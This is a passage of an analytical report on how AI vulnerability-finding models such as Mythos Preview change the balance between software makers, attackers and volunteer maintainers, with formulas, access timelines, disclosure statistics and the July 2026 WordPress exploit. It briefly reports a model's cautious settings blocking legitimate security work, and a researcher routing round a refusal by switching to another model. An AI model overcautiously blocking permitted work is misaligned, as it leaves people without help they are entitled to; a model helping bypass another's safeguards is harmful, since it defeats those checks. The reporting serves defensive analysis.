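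All five attacks came before AI could write serious exploits cheaply, but a shortage of exploit writers did little to slow some of them. WannaCry and NotPetya used a leaked exploit, and Log4Shell was very easy to exploit. WannaCry still came at least 12 days after the leak, and NotPetya about two months after it, so other work must have taken time. If AI makes good exploits common, more flaws in widely used products could lead to attacks like these, although attackers would still have to do that other work.

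The five cases are a poor guide to the effect on obscure products, because attacks become famous when they reach large organisations or many people. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 flaws that attackers were first seen using in 2025, in 672 products from 518 makers. The most frequent targets were firewalls and similar equipment at the edge of a network, followed by the systems that run websites, mainly WordPress and its add-ons. None of the five attacks began with either type of product.

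The figures for the five attacks also cover large victims better than small ones. The NotPetya estimate includes only publicly traded companies. Emsisoft's count depends on breach notices and filings, which may partly explain why 79% of its known victims are in the US. The NHS inquiry did count 595 family doctors' practices with locked computers, but it has no figure for the appointments their patients lost, because nobody collected one.

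## Do well-funded software makers come out ahead?

The Cl0p gang stole data from MOVEit's customers by exploiting a flaw it had found before the product's maker did. AI systems now let software makers search their own code for such flaws much faster, but attackers can use similar systems on the same products. A well-funded maker comes out ahead only if its search leaves attackers with fewer flaws than before and its fixes reach the people who run the software.

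### The race to find the same flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, worked out what happens to an attacker's supply of zero-days when both sides search harder. They treat everyone who wants a product's flaws closed as a single defender. An attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed, so on average:

zero-days left to the attacker = flaws the attacker finds × share of flaws the defender misses

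For a product with 1,000 flaws, the formula gives these results:

| Defender finds | Attacker finds | Zero-days left to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 48 |
| 50% | 50% | 250 |
| 95% | 95% | 48 |
| 5% | 80% | 760 |
| 80% | 5% | 10 |

When both sides search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. If both search harder, the number of flaws the attacker can use grows until each side finds half of all the flaws. After that it shrinks, because the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

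In the last two rows, only one side has a better tool. A maker whose attackers get the tool first faces 76 times as many zero-days as a maker that gets it before its attackers do.

The formula also helps assess an old argument that defenders waste their time looking for flaws because attackers are unlikely to rediscover what defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute it to the security researcher Eric Rescorla. The argument is roughly right when both sides search little. If an attacker finds 5% of the flaws, a defender who goes from finding 5% to 10% cuts the zero-days only from 48 to 45. But if the attacker finds 90%, a defender who goes from 90% to 95% halves them, from 90 to 45.

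Counting flaws can make a defender look safer than they are, since an attacker may need only one good flaw to break in. If both sides put in equal effort, each would have to find more than 99.9% of the 1,000 flaws before the attacker could expect to hold fewer than one usable flaw. Products with several layers of protection do better. If an attacker needs one flaw in each of three layers, and the maker's fixes remove 80% of the usable flaws in every layer, the number of possible combinations falls by more than 99%.

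### Sparse and dense searching

Chauvin describes the same change as a move from sparse to dense searching. Skilled people have always been able to read only a small part of the world's code, so attackers and defenders mostly looked in different places. Fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail, changed this little because someone has to prepare each program for it. An AI system can read most code with little preparation. It can also find flaws that automated tests miss. For example, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that such tests had run five million times.

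Chauvin's best guess is that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and methods, found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code it examined. He reasons that most severe flaws are easy to spot when someone reads the right lines with security in mind, and that nobody had done so for most of this code. He expects exceptions among timing errors, some errors in how programs reuse memory, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. If he is right, no later model will find as many old flaws as Mythos Preview did.

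The formula assumes that the two sides' searches are independent, which is probably too pessimistic for defenders if both sides use similar AI models. Suppose each side finds 500 of the 1,000 flaws. If the searches were independent, they would have 250 in common, and the attacker would have 250 that the defender missed. If similar models led both sides to 400 of the same flaws, the attacker would have only 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimised tools might produce this kind of overlap, and Chauvin expects it when both sides run the same model on the same code.

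There is still little evidence that different searchers find the same bugs. Cloudflare ran other leading models through the search system it had built around Mythos Preview, and they found "a fair number" of the same bugs. Anthropic has also observed that different parties increasingly report the same flaw. But attackers can deliberately search where defenders haven't. Chauvin points out that they already concentrate on code they know defenders haven't fuzzed, and they could do the same with code that defenders haven't searched with AI.

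### Who got the best tools first

In 2026 AI companies decided which defenders got early access to new models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April which organisations would get Mythos Preview first. Besides Anthropic, it named 11 launch partners. Four were large software and cloud companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), three made chips or network equipment (Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco), and two sold security products (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others were the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for all these organisations' use.

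| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | The launch partners and more than 40 others | Use Mythos Preview directly |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they met Anthropic's security requirements | The same |
| 9 June | The public | Use Fable 5, a related model that hands risky security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 |
| 21 August | Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | Have Mythos 5 scan code they own and suggest fixes |
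| 6 October | Security teams and researchers that Anthropic has vetted | Use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions, depending on their work |

The June group came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were in the group. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose the partners because of the scale of possible harm. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

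This is a reasonable way to protect the most people with a limited number of places, and the partners' fixes also protect their customers. But the maker of a program with 50,000 users could never qualify on those grounds. At first, partners also could not freely share what they learned. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had changed its terms to let partners share key information outside the programme, after lawmakers and others argued that the limits put smaller organisations at a disadvantage.

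OpenAI similarly gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of its GPT-5.5 model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. When Fable 5 came out, an Anthropic manager conceded to Axios that the model's cautious settings would block some legitimate security work.

The October change helped smaller defenders most. Regional hospitals, municipal utilities, small security firms, maintainers of open-source software and individual researchers with a record of reported flaws can apply for the broadest of its three tiers, and Anthropic aims to answer within days, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. This tier gives them help analysing flaws and responding to attacks, but little help simulating attacks. In Anthropic's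 tests of multi-stage attacks, its safeguards blocked 46 of 50 attempts. The safeguards on the next tier, which is for authorised break-in tests, blocked none, but only organisations can join that tier, and reviews take weeks.

Large partners thus had the strongest model about four and a half months before ordinary business customers could scan their code with its successor, and six months before a vetted hospital could use a model of that class. Those left out could already find many flaws with models on public sale, but they risked attackers getting a model like Mythos Preview before they did. Anthropic warned in June that other AI companies might release such a model without safeguards.

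A maker's head start stops helping once attackers have the same tool, unless the search finds nearly all the flaws or both sides find the same ones. Suppose a maker finds and fixes 80% of its 1,000 flaws before attackers have the tool. If the attackers then find 80% of the remainder, they have 160 zero-days, more than three times the 48 they had when both sides found 5%. If their tool mostly finds flaws the maker has already fixed, they have very few.

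### What the partners found and fixed

Mozilla provides the clearest before-and-after comparison. Its engineers searched Firefox with Opus 4.6 early in 2026 and fixed 22 security flaws in version 148. They then searched with an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 in version 150, according to an account quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). If nearly all of those 271 were already in the code during the earlier search, Opus 4.6 had found less than a tenth of the flaws present. An attacker with the stronger model would then have had a large advantage over a defender with the weaker one.

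Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that defenders can now win "decisively". Firefox's engineers had never expected to remove every exploitable flaw, and had aimed to make exploits so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. They changed their minds partly because they had found no type of flaw that people can discover and the model cannot (quoted in Nick R.J., 2026, *Mozilla Patched 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*). But a model could find flaws of every type and still miss some. If the 271 flaws Mozilla patched were three-quarters of the total, in line with Chauvin's guess, about 90 would remain.

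Other partners reported similar jumps. According to an update also titled *Project Glasswing*, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Cloudflare runs these systems itself, so it can install fixes without waiting for customers.

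The update also reports that businesses fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Security, a scanning tool then running on the publicly available Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies working on their own code. In the open-source part of the project, where Anthropic had to report flaws to other people, its ledger listed only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed by November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

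The total grew quickly over the summer. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic counts more than 33,000 serious flaws, including some from its own scans of open-source code. Only some partners answered its survey, so it expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. That estimate may be too high, because partners with impressive results had more reason to reply.

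The survey is much less informative about repairs. Todd notes that fewer than half of the partners who answered disclosed how many flaws they had fixed. Outsiders cannot work out the missing numbers because, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without leaving a public record.

Attackers can still exploit a flaw that a maker has found but not fixed. Suppose a maker finds 80% of the 1,000 flaws in its software, and attackers independently find half of the 1,000. If the maker fixes everything it found, the attackers have 100 usable flaws. If it fixes only half of what it found, they have 300. Large companies struggle to fix what they find. In a survey of 214 experts, nearly half of large enterprises closed or shelved findings that nobody had verified (Zorz, 2026, *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability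 findings*).

Makers usually fix severe flaws first and leave minor ones for later, but that has become riskier. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity bugs into one serious exploit, whereas other models would often identify an interesting bug and stop. Cloudflare's results included 1,600 less serious bugs that might once have been safe to leave in a backlog for years.

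### What can still go wrong

A maker that searches its products thoroughly can leave customers who are slow to install fixes worse off, as Chauvin observes, because every fix also gives attackers a clue about the flaw. Suppose attackers can find 50 of a product's 1,000 flaws on their own. The maker then finds and fixes 500 flaws, including about 25 of those 50, and attackers use the fixes to work out how to exploit one in ten of the other 475. A customer who installs every fix at once is now exposed to about 25 flaws instead of 50, while one who installs none is exposed to about 98.

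Makers are publishing far more fixes than they used to. Microsoft's monthly updates covered 169 flaws in April and 118 in May, then 571 in June and 622 in July, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*. These totals overstate the change in Microsoft's own code, which had only 208 of June's flaws. But customers' IT staff have to deal with every flaw in the updates.

A maker can do more for people who install updates late by keeping attackers from reaching the flaw. Cloudflare's *Defend against frontier cyber models* argues that the design of the systems around a flaw matters more than the speed of the fix. Cloudflare sells such protection, so it has an interest in this view. Still, a barrier between a program and the internet can help before anyone has found the flaw, which an update cannot do.

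Checking code before release avoids the trouble with late installers altogether, because a flaw that never reaches customers needs no public fix. Anthropic says that many Glasswing partners now use Mythos Preview for this. The benefit depends on how quickly programmers add new flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe leave out of their basic formula. Suppose a maker's programmers add 100 flaws a year, and an annual search closes a fixed share of all the flaws in the code. The number remaining after each search eventually settles at:

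flaws remaining = flaws added each year × share missed ÷ share closed

If programmers add 100 flaws a year, a yearly search that closes half of all open flaws eventually leaves 100 each year, and one that closes 80% leaves 25. If programmers use AI to write code faster and add 200 flaws a year, the better search leaves 50. The Hacker News cites an estimate from Veracode, a company that sells code-checking tools, that AI systems introduced a security risk in about 44% of code-writing tasks. It also warns that AI-written fixes can create new flaws. In Claude Security, a person has to approve each fix, which limits this risk but takes staff time, which makers are short of.

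Old products are harder on a maker's finances. As with the two routers, a fix for a current product can expose an unsupported one. The maker could search and repair the old product too, but it would be paying engineers to work on something it no longer sells. Some flaws are also very old. Mythos Preview found one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD.

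Even a recent, well-searched product may have many flaws that the next model, or the same model with better instructions, will find. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described how he and his undergraduate students searched the Linux kernel with GPT models older than Mythos. They found about 300 flaws at first, compared with 479 that a newspaper had reported for Mythos. Giving the models a better way to organise the search raised the total to about 600. Training them on the characteristics of known flaws raised it to about 1,000, more than the team could investigate and report.

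These results cast some doubt on Chauvin's estimate. If 479 were 70% to 80% of the kernel's flaws, there would be about 600 to 680 in all, fewer than the students' 1,000. The estimate could still be right, because it covers only severe flaws and some of the students' 1,000 may turn out to be minor or false. The experiment also weakens the idea that similar AI models will lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws, since one team's total more than tripled as it changed how it used its models.

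The number of flaws that both searches found would help to settle the matter. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next, and the same method works for flaws:

estimated total = first search's finds × second search's finds ÷ finds in common

If 400 of the kernel flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 1,200, and the two searches together would have found about 90% of them. If only 100 were on both, the total would be about 4,800, and more than 70% would still be undiscovered. The estimate would be too low if both searches tended to find the same easy flaws. Large makers could do this calculation for their own products by running two different AI systems on the same code and comparing the results.

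## Can volunteer-run projects fix what AI finds?

A company that finds flaws in its own code can assign more engineers to fix them. Many open-source projects have only a few volunteers, and in 2026 people using AI tools sent them reports faster than they could handle them. The best public record of what happened to such reports is Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects, and the maintainers had fixed 629, about one in eight.

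Some of these projects, such as the encryption library OpenSSL, have paid staff. Purely voluntary projects may therefore be doing worse than the average.

### Where the findings stop

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from Anthropic's models | 37,966 | |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Findings the firms judged valid | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
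| Findings Anthropic reported after a review | 1,862 | 31% of valid findings |
| Findings Anthropic reported without one | 3,225 | |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 3,635 | 71% of reports |
| Reported flaws with a later fix | 629 | 12% of reports |

Most findings stall before outside review. A candidate is only a crash or a possible flaw flagged by a model, so one of six outside firms has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and write a report. About 28,000 candidates had reached neither the firms nor the maintainers. The 94% rate may not hold for these, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious. If even half are real, about 14,000 flaws have not been reviewed, and an attacker who finds one in the meantime has a zero-day.

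Anthropic had not sent maintainers about 4,100 findings that had passed review. It blames its own limited capacity, although some findings needed no report because the maintainers already knew about the flaw. It also deliberately holds reports back, depending on how serious they are and how many a project already has. Anthropic said in May that several maintainers were severely short of time and that some had asked it to slow down.

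Once a report arrives, volunteers' capacity limits how many flaws get fixed. Maintainers had not answered 1,452 reports, and had answered at least 3,006 others but not yet fixed the flaws.

By 22 May, Anthropic (2026) had counted 1,596 reports and 97 fixes. The share of reports with a fix has since doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number without one has tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. In May the company said the count of fixes was low because many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally have, it had probably missed some fixes, and its reports were adding to an overloaded system.

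The 90-day explanation is now much weaker. Even if all 629 fixes belonged to the reports sent by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have had no fix more than five months later. Some of them were probably duplicates or false alarms, so the true figure could be lower. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but that average leaves out the slowest cases because it can only include fixed flaws.

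Maintainers fixed about 100 of the reported flaws a month between May and November. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the remaining reports, even if no more arrived.

### 217 fixes or 629?

On 9 November VulnCheck published a much harsher account, in which maintainers had fixed only 217 of the 37,966 findings. By its count, Anthropic had recorded nearly 12,000 more findings since early September but only 15 more fixes. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which gives it a reason to criticize a competitor for attention, but its numbers come from Anthropic's own records.

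The two counts use different records. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in a ledger that Anthropic keeps separately from the dashboard, with an entry for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a coded fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not changed the details. Anthropic names the project and the type of flaw only when the period of secrecy ends. Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw it knows has been fixed, whether or not the maintainer replied.

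Cornelißen, who compared the records, treats the 217 as part of the 629. The other 412 fixes probably belong to flaws still within their secrecy period, or to entries that Anthropic has not updated. VulnCheck's own count of 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic also suggests that 217 is too low, since a CVE usually comes with a fix.

VulnCheck's comparison with 37,966 findings is unfair to the maintainers, because nobody had told them about most of these. VulnCheck's count of fixes is 4% of the 5,087 reports, and Anthropic's is 12%.

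VulnCheck also points out that the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. The jump therefore reflects a clean-up of Anthropic's records, rather than the problem VulnCheck warned about in September, that the longer findings wait, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix them first. Bugs that outsiders already knew about are counted in the 419 entries Anthropic has withdrawn, along with entries it replaced after editing them.

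Maintainers still spent time on the duplicates, because Anthropic had already sent many of them out. Anthropic counted nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports in October and 3,225 after the clean-up. Roughly a third of the October reports were apparently duplicates or later withdrawn by Anthropic.

The most damaging evidence comes from curl, a free program that much other software uses to transfer data over the internet. Anthropic sent 45 reports to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By early November, he and his tools had analysed 34 of them. Of these, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and nine still awaited a decision. VulnCheck argues that this casts doubt on the 94% rate. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment by publication.

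The two results can both be right, because the outside firms judge whether a bug is real, while a maintainer like Stenberg judges whether an attacker could use it. Anthropic counts a bug as valid even if the maintainer will never fix it. For example, a crash that happens only when a program's owner deliberately feeds it a broken settings file is a real bug, but no outsider gains anything from it. VulnCheck also links the curl reports to a newer Anthropic service that skips human review. If that link is correct, the 94% rate never covered them. Curl is also a single project, and it may have fewer real flaws left than most because many people have already searched it.

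Severity ratings have a similar problem. By May, the reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 91% to be real but only 62% to be that serious. VulnCheck cites a later analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that high. A maintainer with time for only a few reports cannot rely on the model's ratings to choose them.

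VulnCheck adds that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 CVEs, or 0.45%. By comparison, attackers had used about 1% of the CVEs from 2025 by the end of that year, according to Pesoli and colleagues. The lower rate is only weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, since many of them had a fix before attackers could learn of them.

### What a report costs the person who receives it

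A maintainer who receives one plausible report may have to work through code that someone else wrote years ago, find out whether an attacker controls the input, and reproduce the problem. If the flaw is real, the maintainer must then fix it without breaking anything else, publish a new release, and warn the makers of products that use the code. Pesoli and colleagues note that a company can budget for these hours, while volunteers do the work on nights and weekends.

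When Anthropic searched Firefox with Opus 4.6, it sent Mozilla 112 reports, of which 22 proved to be vulnerabilities and about four in five did not. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox grew from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert needs between half an hour and two hours to check a report. At that rate, checking 70 would take 35 to 140 hours a month. The upper figure is close to a full-time job, and it doesn't include the time needed to fix anything.

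Projects are also getting different kinds of reports. In January 2026 Stenberg ended curl's payments for reports because people were sending in so many worthless ones written by AI. In May he spent hours on five Mythos findings labelled as confirmed, and was left with one minor flaw. But in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026), Anton Arapov of OpenSSL said Anthropic's recent reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He finds reports with a working exploit especially useful because an engineer can check them at once.

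Better reports can mean more work for maintainers, because a good report leads to a repair and a release, while a bad one can be closed after checking. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, described their procedures as "bursting at the seams" in April (Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). In the same reply, he agreed with a programmer who wanted people with AI tools to send a possible fix with each flaw they make public.

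### Several finders, one flaw

Coordinated disclosure keeps a flaw secret until a fix is ready. This works only if nobody else finds the flaw first, and people who run similar AI tools on the same code often do. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, wrote in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were reporting the same flaws. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, a worker who sorts incoming reports said that waves of nearly identical reports arrive within days of one AI-assisted discovery. The article also covers a Linux flaw that stayed secret for only hours.

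A simple formula shows how quickly secrecy weakens when more people search:

chance that nobody else finds the flaw = (1 − monthly chance for each searcher)^(searchers × months)

Suppose ten other people are searching a project, and each has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw in a month. The chance that none of them finds it is 60% over 30 days and 21% over 90. If one of the ten is a criminal, the chance that he finds it is 5% in the first month and 14% over three months. This growing risk is the argument for the shorter deadlines that Anthropic and Project Zero plan.

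But volunteers may not be able to work faster. If they need 60 days, waiting for the fix carries about a 10% risk that the criminal finds the flaw first. Publishing after 30 days gives every criminal the details for a month while users have no fix to install. A short deadline therefore protects users only if the project can meet it.

Publishing a fix's code can reveal the flaw before the fix is released. Linux developers often post the repair openly and tell only a closed group why it matters, which worked while few outsiders had time to read every change. The programmer Anil Madhavapeddy saw how little time this now gives defenders. A website began receiving probes for a newly fixed flaw within about ten minutes, probably from automated systems that watch public code (Willison 2026). Madhavapeddy then discovered that his own AI agents could find the flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned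 (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). He could have done this well before the fix was public. When Claude Fable refused the task, he switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Some maintainers have responded by no longer keeping reports of lesser flaws secret. Since 26 October, curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be public. This saves Stenberg the work of handling them privately and lets others see that someone has already reported a flaw. It is also risky, because Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could combine minor bugs into a serious exploit.

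### Fixed in the code, missing from the release

Projects usually keep a main copy of their code, where new work goes, and separate copies, called branches, for versions that people already use. *Understanding the Practice of Security Patch Management across Multiple Branches*, a 2022 study, explains that developers do this because many users stay on older versions. A fix in the main copy protects those users only after someone copies it to their branch, which is called backporting, and publishes a new release.

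Roi Nisimi of the company Orca Security searched public projects for security fixes that had never been backported to older versions, and told the podcast host Josh Bressers that his search returned thousands of results (Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*). His company sells security tools, and an automated search will include some false matches, but he says the cases include serious flaws in well-known projects. In most cases the maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability. The note attached to the change often gave the security advisory's number, which made the worst cases easy for him to find and would also make them easy for an attacker to find.

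Nisimi attributes most of these gaps to how the work is organised. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so they have to decide where each fix belongs. Small teams concentrate on new features. Some have set up a label that should make the system copy fixes automatically, but they forget to apply it or don't notice that it has stopped working.

This is worse for users than an ordinary patch gap, because even someone who installs every update on the day it comes out still has the flaw, and anyone can read about it in the project's history. The figure of 629 may therefore overstate the benefit to users. Anthropic describes these flaws in one place as having a released fix, but its glossary requires only that a patch has "landed", which could mean that the patch is in the main copy but not yet in a release.

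### Paying for checks, fixes and tools

The six outside firms check findings before they reach maintainers, to reduce the maintainers' workload. They have filtered out 367 false findings, but they can't check findings as fast as the models produce them. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and reviewed about 6,000. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, 2026) identifies human checking as the bottleneck.

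Anthropic responded with OSS Scanner, a free service that began on 8 October. Its strongest models regularly scan projects that sign up, and maintainers receive reports that no human has checked. The reports explain how to reproduce each suspected flaw and, where possible, how to fix it. Unchecked reports carry no 90-day deadline, though one may start if Anthropic later confirms the flaw. Maintainers can pause the reports or leave the service.

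Penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, assessed 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version of the scanner. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. That is far better than curl's experience, but the test excluded less severe findings, and maintainers did not judge the results.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for projects that can already keep up with confirmed reports of serious flaws. The service mainly accepts established projects that many others depend on. These conditions are sensible because an overloaded volunteer would gain nothing from more reports, but they exclude the projects that most need help. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, observes that the service solves a problem for Anthropic, and that whether it solves one for maintainers depends on how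 much time they have.

A hypothetical volunteer has 20 hours a month and receives ten unchecked reports, half of them real. Each report takes two hours to check, and each real flaw takes another six to fix and release, so the volunteer gets through four reports and fixes two flaws. If someone else removes the false reports and attaches an exploit that cuts checking to half an hour, the volunteer can fix three. If each report also comes with a tested draft that halves the time for the fix, the volunteer can fix all five with time to spare. In this example, drafting fixes helps more than checking reports, provided the drafts are good enough to save the volunteer work.

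Cornelißen's scanning project offers some support. It reported 120 findings to 15 projects, after checking each one and attaching evidence that the maintainer could reproduce, and maintainers have fixed 80%. It averaged eight findings per project, and Anthropic averaged seven and a half, so the number of reports from one sender can't explain the difference in results. The choice of projects might, and so might the unknown number of reports that the 680 projects Anthropic reported to received from other people.

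Funding is arriving too, but much of it can't be used to pay volunteers. In May Anthropic partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that helps maintainers process reports. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic later committed $35 million to organisations that help maintainers secure their code. The $35 million is in credits for using Claude, which can pay for draft fixes and tests but not for the time of the person who has to approve them.

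Governments and large companies have started programmes of their own. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a scheme to collect reports of flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure and coordinate the fixes. A shared collection point could merge duplicate reports before they reach a maintainer. At least five industry projects began within a few months of one another, including Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, and Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. Lightwell focuses on the packages that Red Hat's business customers use. Quincy Castro of the software company Chainguard told Poireault that banks had used the strongest AI models to find flaws they were not equipped to fix.

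Little of this has had time to show results. Anthropic's November count came less than four weeks after OSS Scanner opened, and the rise from 6% to 12% since May could be due to outside help or to the extra months.

### Who inherits an unfixed flaw

A flaw in a volunteer project's code is also a flaw in every product that contains the affected part. Anthropic found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. Most users of such products have never heard of the project, and even the makers may not know they are using its code.

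Delays add up as a fix passes from volunteers to a product's maker to its customers. Suppose volunteers take 60 days to fix a flaw, the maker takes 45 days to include the fix in an update, and a customer takes 43 days to install it, which is Verizon's median for companies. The flaw stays open for 148 days. The fix is public for the last 88, so attackers can use it to work out an exploit. The customer can shorten only the final 43 days.

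Organisations can remain exposed long after a fix is released. Orca Security found that 46% of organisations were still exposed to Log4Shell more than four years after its fix, and 29% to React2Shell, a newer flaw in a popular tool for building websites. Orca sells products that detect such exposure, and it may count an organisation as exposed because of a single forgotten copy of the vulnerable software. Both flaws were well known and had fixes, unlike most of those on Anthropic's list.

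If volunteers never fix a flaw in open-source code, its users are free to repair their own copies. A large software company can do this itself or pay Red Hat to do it. A firm with two programmers would have to discover that it uses the flawed code, write a fix for a program it doesn't understand, and reapply the fix to each new version it installs.

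## What happens to small software products, websites and their users?

Many people depend on software but have no programmer to maintain it. A bakery may run its site on WordPress, a free program for building and managing websites, and take orders through a plugin, an add-on that one developer wrote in their spare time. The baker may also use a browser extension that collects supplier discounts and a delivery planner that an AI system wrote on request. All of this is long-tail software. The products differ mainly in who could repair a flaw and whether the baker would receive the repair automatically.

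| Kind of software | Who looks for flaws | Who can fix them | How a fix reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website plugins | Security companies that specialise in WordPress, and criminals | The developer, often one person | Through the site's update page, or automatically if the owner allows it |
| Self-hosted tools, which owners run on their own servers | A few researchers, if the tool is well known | A small team or company | The owner installs it |
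| Small phone and desktop apps | Hardly anyone | The developer | Through an app store, or by hand |
| Browser extensions | The browser makers' stores, and a few researchers | The developer | Automatically, through the store |
| Abandoned programs | Mostly attackers | Nobody, unless someone takes over the code | It doesn't, so the user has to stop using the program |
| Code that AI writes for one owner | Only the owner, if anyone | The owner, with an AI system's help | The owner replaces the program |

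A product with one developer can have many users. The WordPress project's announcement *Protect The Shire* (2026) counts more than 78,000 plugins and themes (designs for a site's appearance) in its directory. Sixty-nine of the plugins, many by solo developers, each run on over a million sites.

Most known WordPress flaws are in plugins. The software company Swif reports that the security company Patchstack logged 11,334 new flaws in 2025, 91% in plugins and 9% in themes, and that WordPress itself had only six, all minor. Wordfence (2026), which sells a firewall for WordPress sites, counted 289 flaws in the week to 5 July 2026, of which 86 (30%) had no fix.

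### The WordPress attacks of July 2026

WordPress itself has far better defences than its plugins. In July 2026 Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra examine WordPress's code. According to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026), the model found a way to break in after roughly ten hours, using about $25 of computing. Brokers reportedly pay up to $500,000 for an exploit of this kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*. The $25 doesn't include Kues's expertise, and Searchlight Cyber, which sells security services, benefits from a striking figure.

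The attack combines two flaws. Kues reported CVE-2026-63030, an error in how WordPress handles several requests sent together, and three other researchers separately reported CVE-2026-60137, which exposes a site's database, according to Expert Insights' *WordPress Force-Pushes Fix For WP2Shell*. Together, the flaws let a stranger create an administrator account and take over a site, even one with no plugins. Versions 6.9 and 7.0 had both flaws, and version 6.8 had only the database flaw.

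| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 17 July | WordPress's security team warns hosting companies and network operators, who start blocking the attack |
| 17 July | WordPress releases the fix and forces automatic updates. Wordfence sees the first probe at 23:29 UTC and the first clear attack attempt 13 minutes later |
| 18–19 July | Researchers work out the flaws from the fix and publish exploits, and mass attacks begin |
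| 20 July | Searchlight Cyber publishes the technical details |
| 21 July | CISA adds both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, with a deadline of 24 July |

Most of these dates come from Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). On the day of the release, WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg wrote in *Important Security Update* (2026) on ma.tt that blocking by hosts and networks had already protected the vast majority of sites.

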